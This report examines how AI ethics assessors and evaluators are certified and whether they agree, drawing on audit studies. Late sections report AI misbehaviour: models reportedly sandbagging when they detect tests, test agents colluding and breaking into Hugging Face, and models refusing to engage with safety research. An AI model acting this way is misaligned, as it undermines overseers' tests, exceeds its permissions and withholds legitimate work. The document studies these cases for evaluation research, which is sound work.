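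The rules on training are stricter. The final draft treats offering both training and certification as a threat to an organisation's impartiality, which the organisation must document and reduce. It must not suggest that its course makes certification easier or cheaper, or insist on that course when other training would achieve the same result. Trainers should not examine candidates they taught unless the certifier can show how it controls the conflict of interest. The February draft also bars people who trained or examined a candidate from making the final decision.

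IEEE's current arrangements might not pass. According to IEEE, candidates for the professional credential must pay for the exam and for either self-study or a virtual course. This appears to require them to buy IEEE's own training. IEEE could argue that no equivalent course exists, or that an organisation can require preparation in a method it invented. The second argument is a reasonable case for requiring candidates to learn the method, but it would not explain why someone who had learned it elsewhere should pay for the course.

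The February draft requires the certifier to confirm that a person is still competent before renewing their certification. The certifier has to consider methods such as on-site assessment, interviews, work records and another exam, and the person's own declaration is not enough. The interval between renewals should depend partly on how fast the technology changes and how much harm an incompetent person could do. For both reasons, three years looks rather long for someone who judges AI systems.

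Between renewals, a certifier may, but need not, monitor the work of the people it has certified ("surveillance" in the standard). A scheme can therefore meet the standard without reviewing any verdicts before a certificate is due for renewal, and perhaps without reviewing any at renewal.

The new edition also has rules for certifiers that use AI, such as to mark answers or watch candidates during an online exam. The final draft requires them to keep monitoring the AI, check its results with subject experts, provide human oversight and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. If candidates interact with the AI, the certifier must tell them and obtain their acknowledgement. The February draft would also have made certifiers publish how much they use AI, but the final draft dropped that clause, so candidates who don't interact with the AI might never learn that it marked their essays.

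Most existing accreditations still refer to the 2012 edition. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American accreditation body, gives certifiers until 27 March 2029 to move to the new one. It will suspend any certifier that misses the deadline and cancel its accreditation if it cannot resolve the problem within six months (IAS, 2026).

### Reliable exams and reliable assessors

The standard's promise of reliability applies to candidates' exam scores, not to the assessments they carry out once certified, which matter most to a client. ISO/IEC defines reliability as how far "examination scores are consistent" across different times, places, versions of the exam and examiners. Its definition of validity likewise covers only whether the assessment of the candidate measures what it should.

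An exam could be perfectly reliable in this sense and still certify people who would rarely agree. Suppose the privacy lawyer and the machine-learning engineer both take a 40-question multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 65%. Each gets exactly 26 questions right and would get the same score on any date and any version of the exam. If the 14 questions each got wrong were all different, the two would have given different answers to 28 of the 40. If all the questions were equally hard and their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 18. Multiple-choice exams do especially well on the standard's definition because there are no examiners to disagree.

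A different kind of exam would bring the two meanings closer together. Suppose candidates judged short extracts from assessment files as pass or fail, and the certifier compared their verdicts with reference verdicts. If the pass mark were 90%, any two successful candidates would agree on at least 80% of the extracts, because each could differ from the reference verdicts on at most 10%. At a pass mark of 65%, the minimum would be only 30%. A high pass mark on realistic cases limits how much newly certified people can disagree, at least on cases like those in the exam.

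The standard requires a certifier to monitor the reliability of its examiners, who judge candidates, but not that of the assessors it certifies, who judge products. This difference is odd, because both groups apply written criteria to complicated evidence, and the same training problems affect both.

The drafts would let a certifier go further and make an annual calibration exercise part of its surveillance or a condition of renewal. If the scheme's rules included the exercise, the accreditation body could check that the certifier had run it. This check is probably the most useful thing that accreditation could add, because it would stop a scheme from quietly abandoning calibration when money was short or the results were embarrassing.

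### Which AI credentials have accreditation?

Accreditation for AI credentials is new, and the best-documented examples concern management systems. TRECCERT, a certification company, announced that ANAB had accredited its Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor credentials, which cover setting up and checking AI management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) says UKAS accredited its two equivalent credentials on 18 August 2026. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, dated 3 November, still refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024.

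PECB and TRECCERT both advertise a world first. PECB claims only to be the first accredited by UKAS, while TRECCERT claims the first accreditation of its kind from any national body. TRECCERT's claim is doubtful because the Standards Council of Canada (2025) had already included "ISO 42001 Artificial intelligence" in one certifier's schedule in February 2025, in what appears to be a list of credentials for people.

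PECB's credentials are for people who implement and audit management systems, although PECB also describes them as covering "AI systems". Holding one does not show that an auditor can judge whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

Accreditation normally covers named credentials, not everything a certifier sells. For example, the digital badge for PECB's *Artificial Intelligence Professional* mentions that UKAS and IAS have accredited PECB to certify people, but PECB named only the two credentials for ISO/IEC 42001 in its August announcement. An employer who sees the badge should ask which accreditation body, if any, covers that credential.

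The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a popular credential in AI governance, but IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists only four accredited credentials, all in privacy. IEEE's CertifAIEd credentials do not appear to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024 either. IEEE's description of the professional certification mentions no accreditation, whereas PECB and TRECCERT advertise theirs prominently.

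Small schemes may struggle to qualify for accreditation even if they are well run. IAPP says its two smallest credentials, in Canadian and Asian privacy law, do not yet have the test data to seek it. A certifier needs enough exam results to show, for instance, that different versions of an exam are equally hard. IEEE may face the same problem, because few people hold its professional certification so far. A lack of accreditation is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is poor, but it leaves clients to rely on the operator's own claims about quality.

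Credentials also differ in how much experience they require. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer* requires five years' work experience, including two with AI management systems, and 300 hours on relevant projects. IEEE requires one year of work with AI. PECB's requirement should screen out complete beginners, but the studies of research reviewers give little reason to think it would make credential holders agree with one another.

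### Auditors of AI management systems

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors. These bodies have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adds requirements on processes, structure and resources to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. UKAS has accredited TUV UK as well as BSI for this work, according to UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026).

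These rules apply to the certification body, not the individual auditor. The body must ensure that the people it sends are competent to audit an AI management system, and an auditor's personal credential is at most part of the evidence. One advantage is that the body can send a lawyer and an engineer together, so neither needs both kinds of expertise. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires the body to watch its auditors at work from time to time, while surveillance under ISO/IEC 17024 is optional.

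An observer usually considers whether the auditor asked sensible questions and followed the procedure, not whether the two of them would reach the same verdict. To measure agreement, the observer would have to reach a separate verdict before hearing the auditor's, as Ofsted's pairs of inspectors were supposed to do. Certification bodies could add this step at little extra cost, because they already pay for the visits and the observer would only need to fill in a form before conferring with the auditor.

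### Do stricter requirements produce better auditors?

Accountancy offers a good test of whether making a credential harder to get improves assessors' work, because American states raised their requirements at different times. Certified public accountants (CPAs) audit companies' financial statements, and the company under audit pays, as it does in most AI assessments. States used to require CPAs to have 120 semester hours of college education, or about four years, but in the 1980s they began raising this to 150.

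Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compared universities in states that had adopted the 150-hour rule, which requires an extra year of college, with universities in states that had not yet adopted it. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam takers by 15%. There were fewer weak candidates, who fail all four parts of the exam in one sitting, but also fewer strong candidates, who pass all four at once. The extra year is expensive for strong candidates too, and they probably have better alternatives.

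Barrios then studied the online résumés of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states to see whether those who qualified under the rule did better at work. They did not earn promotion faster, become partners sooner or stay longer with their employers. They left public accounting at about the same rate as other CPAs. The job descriptions in their résumés were slightly shorter and no more or less complex, although supporters had expected the rule to improve communication skills.

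Promotion is an indirect measure of how good an auditor is, since firms may promote people who please clients. Barrios gives two reasons to take the measures seriously. Promotion and tenure were related to audit quality across states, and CPAs with a master's degree did earn promotion faster, so the data were good enough to detect at least one difference. Barrios also warns that people choose what to put in a résumé, and that the rule may have had benefits these measures missed.

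Later research supports this. According to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*, a study by Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter found that the rule deterred minority candidates most and did not reduce misconduct by CPAs. At least half of the states have since created routes that replace some of the required education with work experience.

Every CPA in these studies had passed the same national exam, so the studies tested only the extra education and do not show that the licence is useless. Candidates could also meet the education rule with courses that had little to do with accounting, which makes it a poor comparison for a day of practice on real cases. The studies do suggest that requiring more years of study is not enough reason to expect better verdicts. An AI ethics scheme that required a master's degree might lose good candidates without improving agreement between assessors,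 and the money spent on that requirement could instead pay for a calibration exercise.

A more direct test would compare the verdicts of certified and uncertified assessors on the same AI products. Nobody seems to have published one. Even if the certified assessors did better, certification might not be the reason, because people who seek a credential may already be more careful.

### The UK's plan for a profession

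The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that more than 524 companies offer AI assurance in the UK, which includes audits, testing and other ways of checking whether AI systems deserve trust. It describes the quality of their services as unclear. When the roadmap came out in September 2025, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued a certification in AI assurance.

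The government compared three ways to improve quality and left the certification of AI products outside the plan.

| Option | What it would show | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | An individual has the right skills | The training hardly exists yet, and the limits of the profession are unclear |
| Certify processes | A firm carries out a task, such as a bias audit, in a recognised way | It is slow and costly, services are often tailored to the client, and best practice is still changing |
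| Accredit firms | A firm is competent, impartial and consistent | There are few standards to judge firms against, and their services vary widely |

It chose the first option for the near term because it considered the market too immature for the other two. Of the three, though, certifying processes would do most to make assessors agree. A professional credential leaves each assessor free to choose a method, whereas two firms that calculate a hiring tool's selection rates by the same method from the same data should get the same answer.

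The government's best argument against certifying processes is that certification could imply a consensus that does not exist. This is a serious problem for a criterion such as accountability, where an official method might just be one group's opinion. It is less serious for measuring bias, where BSI's auditing service already uses an international standard. The government could have recommended process certification for measurements with settled methods and left the rest to professional judgement.

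The roadmap also doesn't clearly distinguish training from certification. It presents professional certification as a chance to develop knowledge, and suggests that the government could require "accredited trainers" to deliver it. Under ISO/IEC 17024, certification tests what people can do, and a certifier that also trains candidates has a conflict of interest to manage. A scheme built on the roadmap's description could end up issuing course certificates and calling them professional certification.

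Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train their own AI auditors because outside courses are expensive or not practical enough. In-house training may make verdicts consistent within a firm but not between firms. A shared skills framework would help only if it included shared cases, since firms can teach "ethical compliance" and mean different things by it.

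Progress since then has been modest. In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to lay the foundations of the new profession, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and other members include UKAS, BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory. The consortium initially has one year to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information assessors need from clients. Professional certification or registration would come later.

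None of these tasks involves checking whether assessors agree. The National Physical Laboratory, which is setting up a centre for AI measurement, would be well placed to check this by giving the same file to assessors from ten firms before anyone designs an exam. If their judgements agreed on some criteria but not on others, the consortium would know which parts of the job it could reasonably certify people to do and which still needed clearer criteria.

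## Can assessors agree with each other and still be wrong?

If assessors from ten firms all passed a product after reading the same file, the product might be sound, or all ten might have missed the same fault. The agreement figures would be the same in either case. Suppose a privacy lawyer and a machine-learning engineer use the same checklist to assess 100 hiring tools, 40 of which have a serious fault. The checklist covers the fault in ten of these tools, which favour men, but not the fault in the other 30, which mark applicants down for having taken time off sick.

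| | Sound tools | Tools that favour men | Tools that penalise illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Lawyer fails | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Engineer fails | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The two assessors agree on 99 of the 100 tools, with a kappa of 0.94. But each misses at least 30 of the 40 faulty tools, and a third of the tools they both pass are faulty.

*Null Compliance* points out that audits under New York's hiring law cover only race and gender. Two auditors could therefore calculate identical figures for a tool without learning that it screens out disabled people.

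Assessors can also go wrong together because they rely on the same documents. If a developer's report describes bias tests on an old version of the tool, everyone who trusts the report will make the same mistake.

Reports can also match because they come from the same template. In *Delve*, an anonymous author called deepdelver accused the compliance start-up Delve of generating identical audit reports for all its clients. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Even if Delve is right, matching reports would be poor evidence that auditors reached the same conclusions independently.

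Finally, assessors may all lean towards a pass. The best measurements of this come from factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required some industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the other rules for auditors looked strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, the regulator recertified teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

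Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was probably less than it cost to take and analyse all the samples.
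3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. These repeat readings were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Two auditors who each passed 93% of the plants would agree on at least 86% of them, regardless of the plants' actual emissions.

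The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

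Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, with staff who had the same degrees and training in both cases. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the result.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

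Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. J-PAL says that software now makes the matches, so neither auditors nor officials can choose them.

Parts of this system would suit AI ethics assessment. IEEE could charge every client a fixed fee and pick the assessor at random from those who know the industry and speak the language. That would prevent clients from shopping for a lenient assessor, even if nobody knew the right verdict. Back-checks are harder to copy. The Gujarat auditors seem to have invented many of their readings, which a second measurement could expose. An ethics assessor who accepts weak evidence of accountability may be sincere, and no instrument would show how much too generous they were.

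### Who finds violations in clothing and toy factories?

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines auditors whose work is closer to ethics assessment. They visit factories that supply well-known brands and check working conditions against a code of conduct. The study covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

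| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more skills course for the team's most-trained member | About 2% more |
| Longer experience at the auditing company | More, but with diminishing gains |
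| A team member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Training in a certification standard | No clear difference |

The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories don't explain the results. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. But this was not an experiment, so something else could have changed along with the teams.

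The kind of training seems to have mattered. The skills courses taught auditors to interpret national labour laws and detect falsified payrolls, for example. Training in the rules and protocols of a particular standard had no detectable effect, and neither did a graduate degree, much as the extra year of college had little effect on American accountants. An AI ethics course might therefore do better to spend an afternoon on how a developer's test results can mislead than on the scheme's paperwork.

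Incentives mattered too. Audits recorded about 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, while each extra skills course was associated with about 0.14 more, so it would take roughly four courses to offset the difference. Incentives had a much larger effect in Gujarat, perhaps because plants there could choose their auditor, whereas the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A scheme that can make only one reform should probably start with who chooses and pays the assessor. Training is still worthwhile, because even independent assessors will miss a falsified payroll if they can't recognise one.

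The main weakness of the factory study is that nobody repeated the audits to check which teams were right, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more observant or just fussier. The same is true of Seattle's food inspectors. But in Gujarat, back-checks showed that the higher readings were closer to the truth.

Auditors can also miss faults that their checklist does cover. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some could not escape because of locked emergency exits and barred windows, both of which the standard prohibited.

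Other faults may go unreported because of who the auditors are. According to ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’*, an analysis of factory audits found 235,000 breaches over three years, of which only 935 (0.4%) were specific to gender. Such breaches may be rare, or auditors may be missing them. Auditors told Short and colleagues that female workers speak more openly to women. Two all-male teams could therefore hear no complaints at the same factory and agree, wrongly, that there was no harassment.

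### Who applies for a certificate?

The value of a certificate also depends on which companies apply for one. Suppose 10% of AI products have a serious fault, and their developers are three times as likely as others to apply because they have more need to reassure customers. A quarter of applicants would then have faulty products. If assessors caught half of these and passed every sound product, 14% of certified products would be faulty, compared with 10% of all products. Assessors would have to catch more than two-thirds of the faulty products for certified products to be faulty less often than products overall.

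*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that 5.4% of websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The study covered about half a million popular sites and judged them by automated tests from SiteAdvisor, a company that looked for unsafe websites. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

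TRUSTe's sites tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail. But they still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though 287 is too few to be sure that its sites were better than average. Its checks were slow, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

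TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. These claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because if untrustworthy sites were much more likely to apply, turning away 12% of applicants would not offset that.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor was testing something else. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so its staff could have applied the rules correctly, and agreed with one another, while approving sites that flooded people with junk mail. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Similarly, customers could easily mistake an AI ethics certificate for proof that someone had tested how the product behaves.

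The first AI ethics certificates may be a poor guide to later ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by how the sites behaved several years later. By January 2006 it had 1,554 members, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. Early volunteers such as Vienna may be unusually careful, and a scheme should keep checking as its logo becomes more valuable to less careful companies.

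### Checking verdicts without an answer key

Edelman and the Gujarat researchers could compare verdicts with measurements. Many ethical criteria have no such measurement, so an assessment scheme has to combine several imperfect checks.

Planted faults, which a scheme can also use for calibration, show directly how much assessors miss. The scheme should mix in files with no planted fault, because an assessor who fails everything would otherwise get full marks. The method works for facts, but less well for a criterion like "inaction, delay and indifference", because the organisers would first have to agree on what counts as indifference. They can also plant only the faults they have thought of. If nobody at the scheme has considered applicants with long illnesses, faults that affect them will be missing from both the checklist and the test. Outsiders, such as disability groups or people whom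 a hiring tool has rejected, should therefore design some of the faults.

Later incidents can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but they are rare and slow to appear. Suppose a sound product has a 2% chance of a serious public incident each year, and a faulty one has a 10% chance. If a scheme had certified 20 products, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 33% if all were sound and 88% if all were faulty. A scheme as small as CertifAIEd would need many years of incident records to learn much from them.

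Many ethical harms also never become incidents. For example, a rejected applicant rarely finds out that the tool was unfair. Complaints can fill some of this gap if someone independent investigates them. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything. Either nearly all the complaints were groundless or TRUSTe judged its own members poorly.

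An expert panel can provide a reference verdict where no measurement exists. If five experts each have an 80% chance of being right and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right 94% of the time. But if a shared misreading lowers each expert's chance to 40%, the majority will be right 32% of the time, less often than a single expert. Panels should therefore include people from outside the scheme who did not take its course.

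For trade-offs between values, a panel is more useful for setting the range of reasonable verdicts. If seven experts split four to three on whether a simplified rejection email is acceptable, the scheme should not count either verdict as a mistake. If all seven reject it, an assessor who passed it should have to explain why. This would catch eccentric verdicts, though the range would still depend on who sat on the panel.

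Technical tests are the closest equivalent to the Gujarat back-checks. A tester could send a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one in each pair shows a year off work through illness, and compare the scores. If the tool scored the application with the year off lower in most pairs, an assessor who had passed the tool on fairness would need to justify that judgment. The test would not show whether a small penalty was acceptable, or whether the employer had a good reason for it.

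Testers can check some organisational criteria too. To test for indifference, they could send a company complaints under invented names and see how long it takes to reply and whether anything changes. This measures only part of the criterion, and a company could learn to answer complaints quickly without solving them, but it would be better evidence than a written complaints policy. A scheme that can make only one check should probably run technical tests on a random sample of certified products, because these depend least on the developer's documents and the assessors' shared assumptions.

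### Does pressing for agreement make assessments shallower?

Some people object that assessors under pressure to agree will check only what is easy to verify, such as whether a complaints policy exists, and not whether anyone acts on complaints. The factory study shows how this could happen. Short and colleagues excluded several kinds of violation from their counts, including violations of workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively, because auditors applied the criteria only at certain factories or interpreted them differently from country to country. That was sensible for a statistical comparison, but a certification scheme that dropped the same criteria would improve its agreement figures and stop checking whether workers could form a union.

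The usual reply is that loose criteria make arbitrary verdicts hard to challenge. If a criterion says only that a company must be accountable, an assessor can defend almost any decision, and a developer who gets an unfair fail cannot show that it is wrong. Loose criteria also make leniency hard to detect. Duflo and colleagues could expose auditors' false reports in Gujarat because the law set numerical limits. If the law had required only "responsible" emissions, the auditors could have passed the same plants without reporting any false numbers.

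The reply is stronger than the objection for verdicts, but weaker for finding faults. Suppose two assessors each find 60% of a product's faults. Together they will find only 60% if they find the same ones, but 84% on average if their searches are independent. Assessors should therefore look in different places and then apply the same standard to what they find. A single agreement figure combines fault-finding and verdicts, so it could penalise an assessor for noticing something that everyone else had missed.

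To encourage a wider search, the scheme could end every assessment with an open question about the most serious harm that the criteria do not cover. It would leave the answers out of its agreement figures and have someone investigate them. If the engineer reported that a hiring tool seemed to penalise illness, and tests confirmed it, the scheme could add a question about illness to its checklist and recheck the hiring tools it had already certified.

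## What does this mean for third-party evaluation of advanced AI?

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer examines an AI model or the company behind it. Evaluators of the most advanced models are usually specialists, such as biologists who test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. They measure more than ethics assessors do, but many of their most important conclusions still depend on judgement.

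SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes both kinds of work. SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship model for biological risks before its release in November 2026. In one test, the model received requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, and two people counting its refusals should get the same number. An early variant rarely refused when the filters outside the model were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

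SecureBio also had to interpret its results. It describes the model's biology skills as showing mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change, but no test defines how large a step change must be. Evaluators could also disagree about whether the perfect score on refusals proves that the problem was fixed. OpenAI knew what kind of request had exposed it, so some evaluators might first want to try requests that OpenAI had not heard about.

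### What evaluators can count and what they have to judge

The table pairs four common judgements with a related question that a computer program could answer.

| What the evaluator has to judge | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| Does the developer's safety argument hold? | How often does the model refuse a fixed set of dangerous requests? |
| Is the remaining risk "low"? | How many tasks does the model complete on a test of dangerous skills? |
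| Does the model's conduct show deception? | Does the model's account of what it did match the computer's log? |
| Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Did it run the promised tests before the release date? |

A developer's safety argument resembles the Case for Ethics that a CertifAIEd client submits. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it refused all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. A program can confirm the count, but an evaluator has to decide whether those requests resemble what a determined attacker would try, such as splitting one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones.

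Evaluators can also use the same word for a risk but disagree about how large it is. One might call a risk "low" if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 a year, and another if it is below one in 100, so both could sign the same report. Asking each for a number would reveal the tenfold difference.

Deception is harder still to judge, because it depends on why a model did something. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The team found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to engage with the research. Counting the refusals is easy, but evaluators could disagree about what they mean. A model that openly declines a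 task has not deceived anyone, though it has still held up the work. "Confirmed" also implies a standard of proof, and a team with a lower standard might have reported suspected cases.

Evaluators may need judgment even to check a company against its own safety framework, which sounds like the simplest of the four because the company wrote the rules. They can check dates and documents, but if the company promises "adequate" safeguards, they have to decide what is adequate. Vague promises also make it hard for anyone to show that the company broke them. The expert grades in the *AI Safety Index* cover these frameworks, but the institute that publishes the index keeps individual grades confidential.

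Automatic scores have their own problems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. It warns that combined scores are hard to trust, partly because models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test and partly because benchmarks duplicate one another. Two evaluators using different benchmarks could therefore appear to confirm each other's findings when they had measured the same thing twice.

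In the same study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's score on several benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. They used item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch correction for strict raters. Evaluators could spend some of the money saved on second opinions about questions that no benchmark can answer.

### How often do AI safety researchers agree?

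Nobody seems to have published a study in which several evaluators separately judged the same developer's safety argument. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 safety research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field.

Four researchers separately scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues worked out which of two proposals each researcher preferred, and checked how often the two researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. Random choices would match about half the time.

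| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion did not help overall. Only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion clearly beat chance, at 68% across 65 comparisons. The 95% interval would be about 56% to 78% if the comparisons were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same few researchers and proposals appear many times.

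This study's design is worth copying because comparing each pair's judgments with those of people outside its discussion can reveal disagreement that the discussion hid. An evaluation team's unanimous conclusion after a meeting is weak evidence that a second team would reach the same one.

Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from the clearest cases. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores were higher for the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so this is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.54. In this estimate, the scores for the two proposals often come from different people. A more common measure uses only researchers who scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

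Both figures are therefore for cases that someone found easy. An evaluator deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release cannot skip close calls. For that job, the figures for all the researchers' judgements, 53% and 49%, may be a better warning.

The researchers' recorded discussions show why they disagreed. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

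| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently, or combined them differently | 21% |
| One of them misread the proposal | 17% |
| One of them did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the original question | 5% |
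| Other reasons | 19% |

Better writing, more careful reading and a summary of earlier work might remove up to 37% of these disagreements. The two largest categories, which together make up 44%, would be much harder to remove. Assessors cannot learn from practice with a marking guide whether a safety technique that works on today's models will work on next year's. Verdicts on advanced AI probably depend on such forecasts even more than verdicts on research proposals do, because an evaluator has to consider what millions of users might do with a model after its release.

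The study may also make experts look worse than they are. Each researcher had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and sometimes judged work outside their own speciality. In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader made the fair criticism that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. Evaluation teams given several weeks might agree with each other much more often, though no published figure shows that they would.

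AI judges would not solve the problem yet. The best model in the August test, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it got only about four of the other 18 right. Models tended to reward the proposal that best answered the original question, although they were told not to focus on that. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

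### Can readers compare two reports on the same model?

Published evaluation reports often leave out what readers would need to compare two evaluators' conclusions about the same model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some written by developers and some by outsiders. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered nine kinds of information.

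On average, the reports scored 1.25 for explaining what they evaluated, 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and only 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. Only three of the 20 reports scored above 0 for integrity, and all three came from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). The seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and AISI) all scored 0. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so these evaluators may have been entirely independent, but readers could not have known that from the reports.

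Three of the reports, one each from OpenAI, METR and AISI, were about o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. All three gave minimal information about access and none about integrity. If two of the teams had disagreed about whether o1 was dangerous, a reader would have struggled to tell whether one had used a different version, had more time or applied a stricter standard.

Reports on the same event can also address different questions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also judged that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

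OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI, California and METR could all be right, because METR was explaining what the agents did, while California was assigning blame. Learning whether evaluators agree about an agent's motives would require a second team to answer the same question from the same records before reading METR's answer.

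### Who may evaluate an advanced model?

Governments have started to demand outside evaluations without knowing how well evaluators agree. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises four measures that state legislatures passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for laws like these and advised lawmakers on some of them.

On 29 September 2026, the White House released a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

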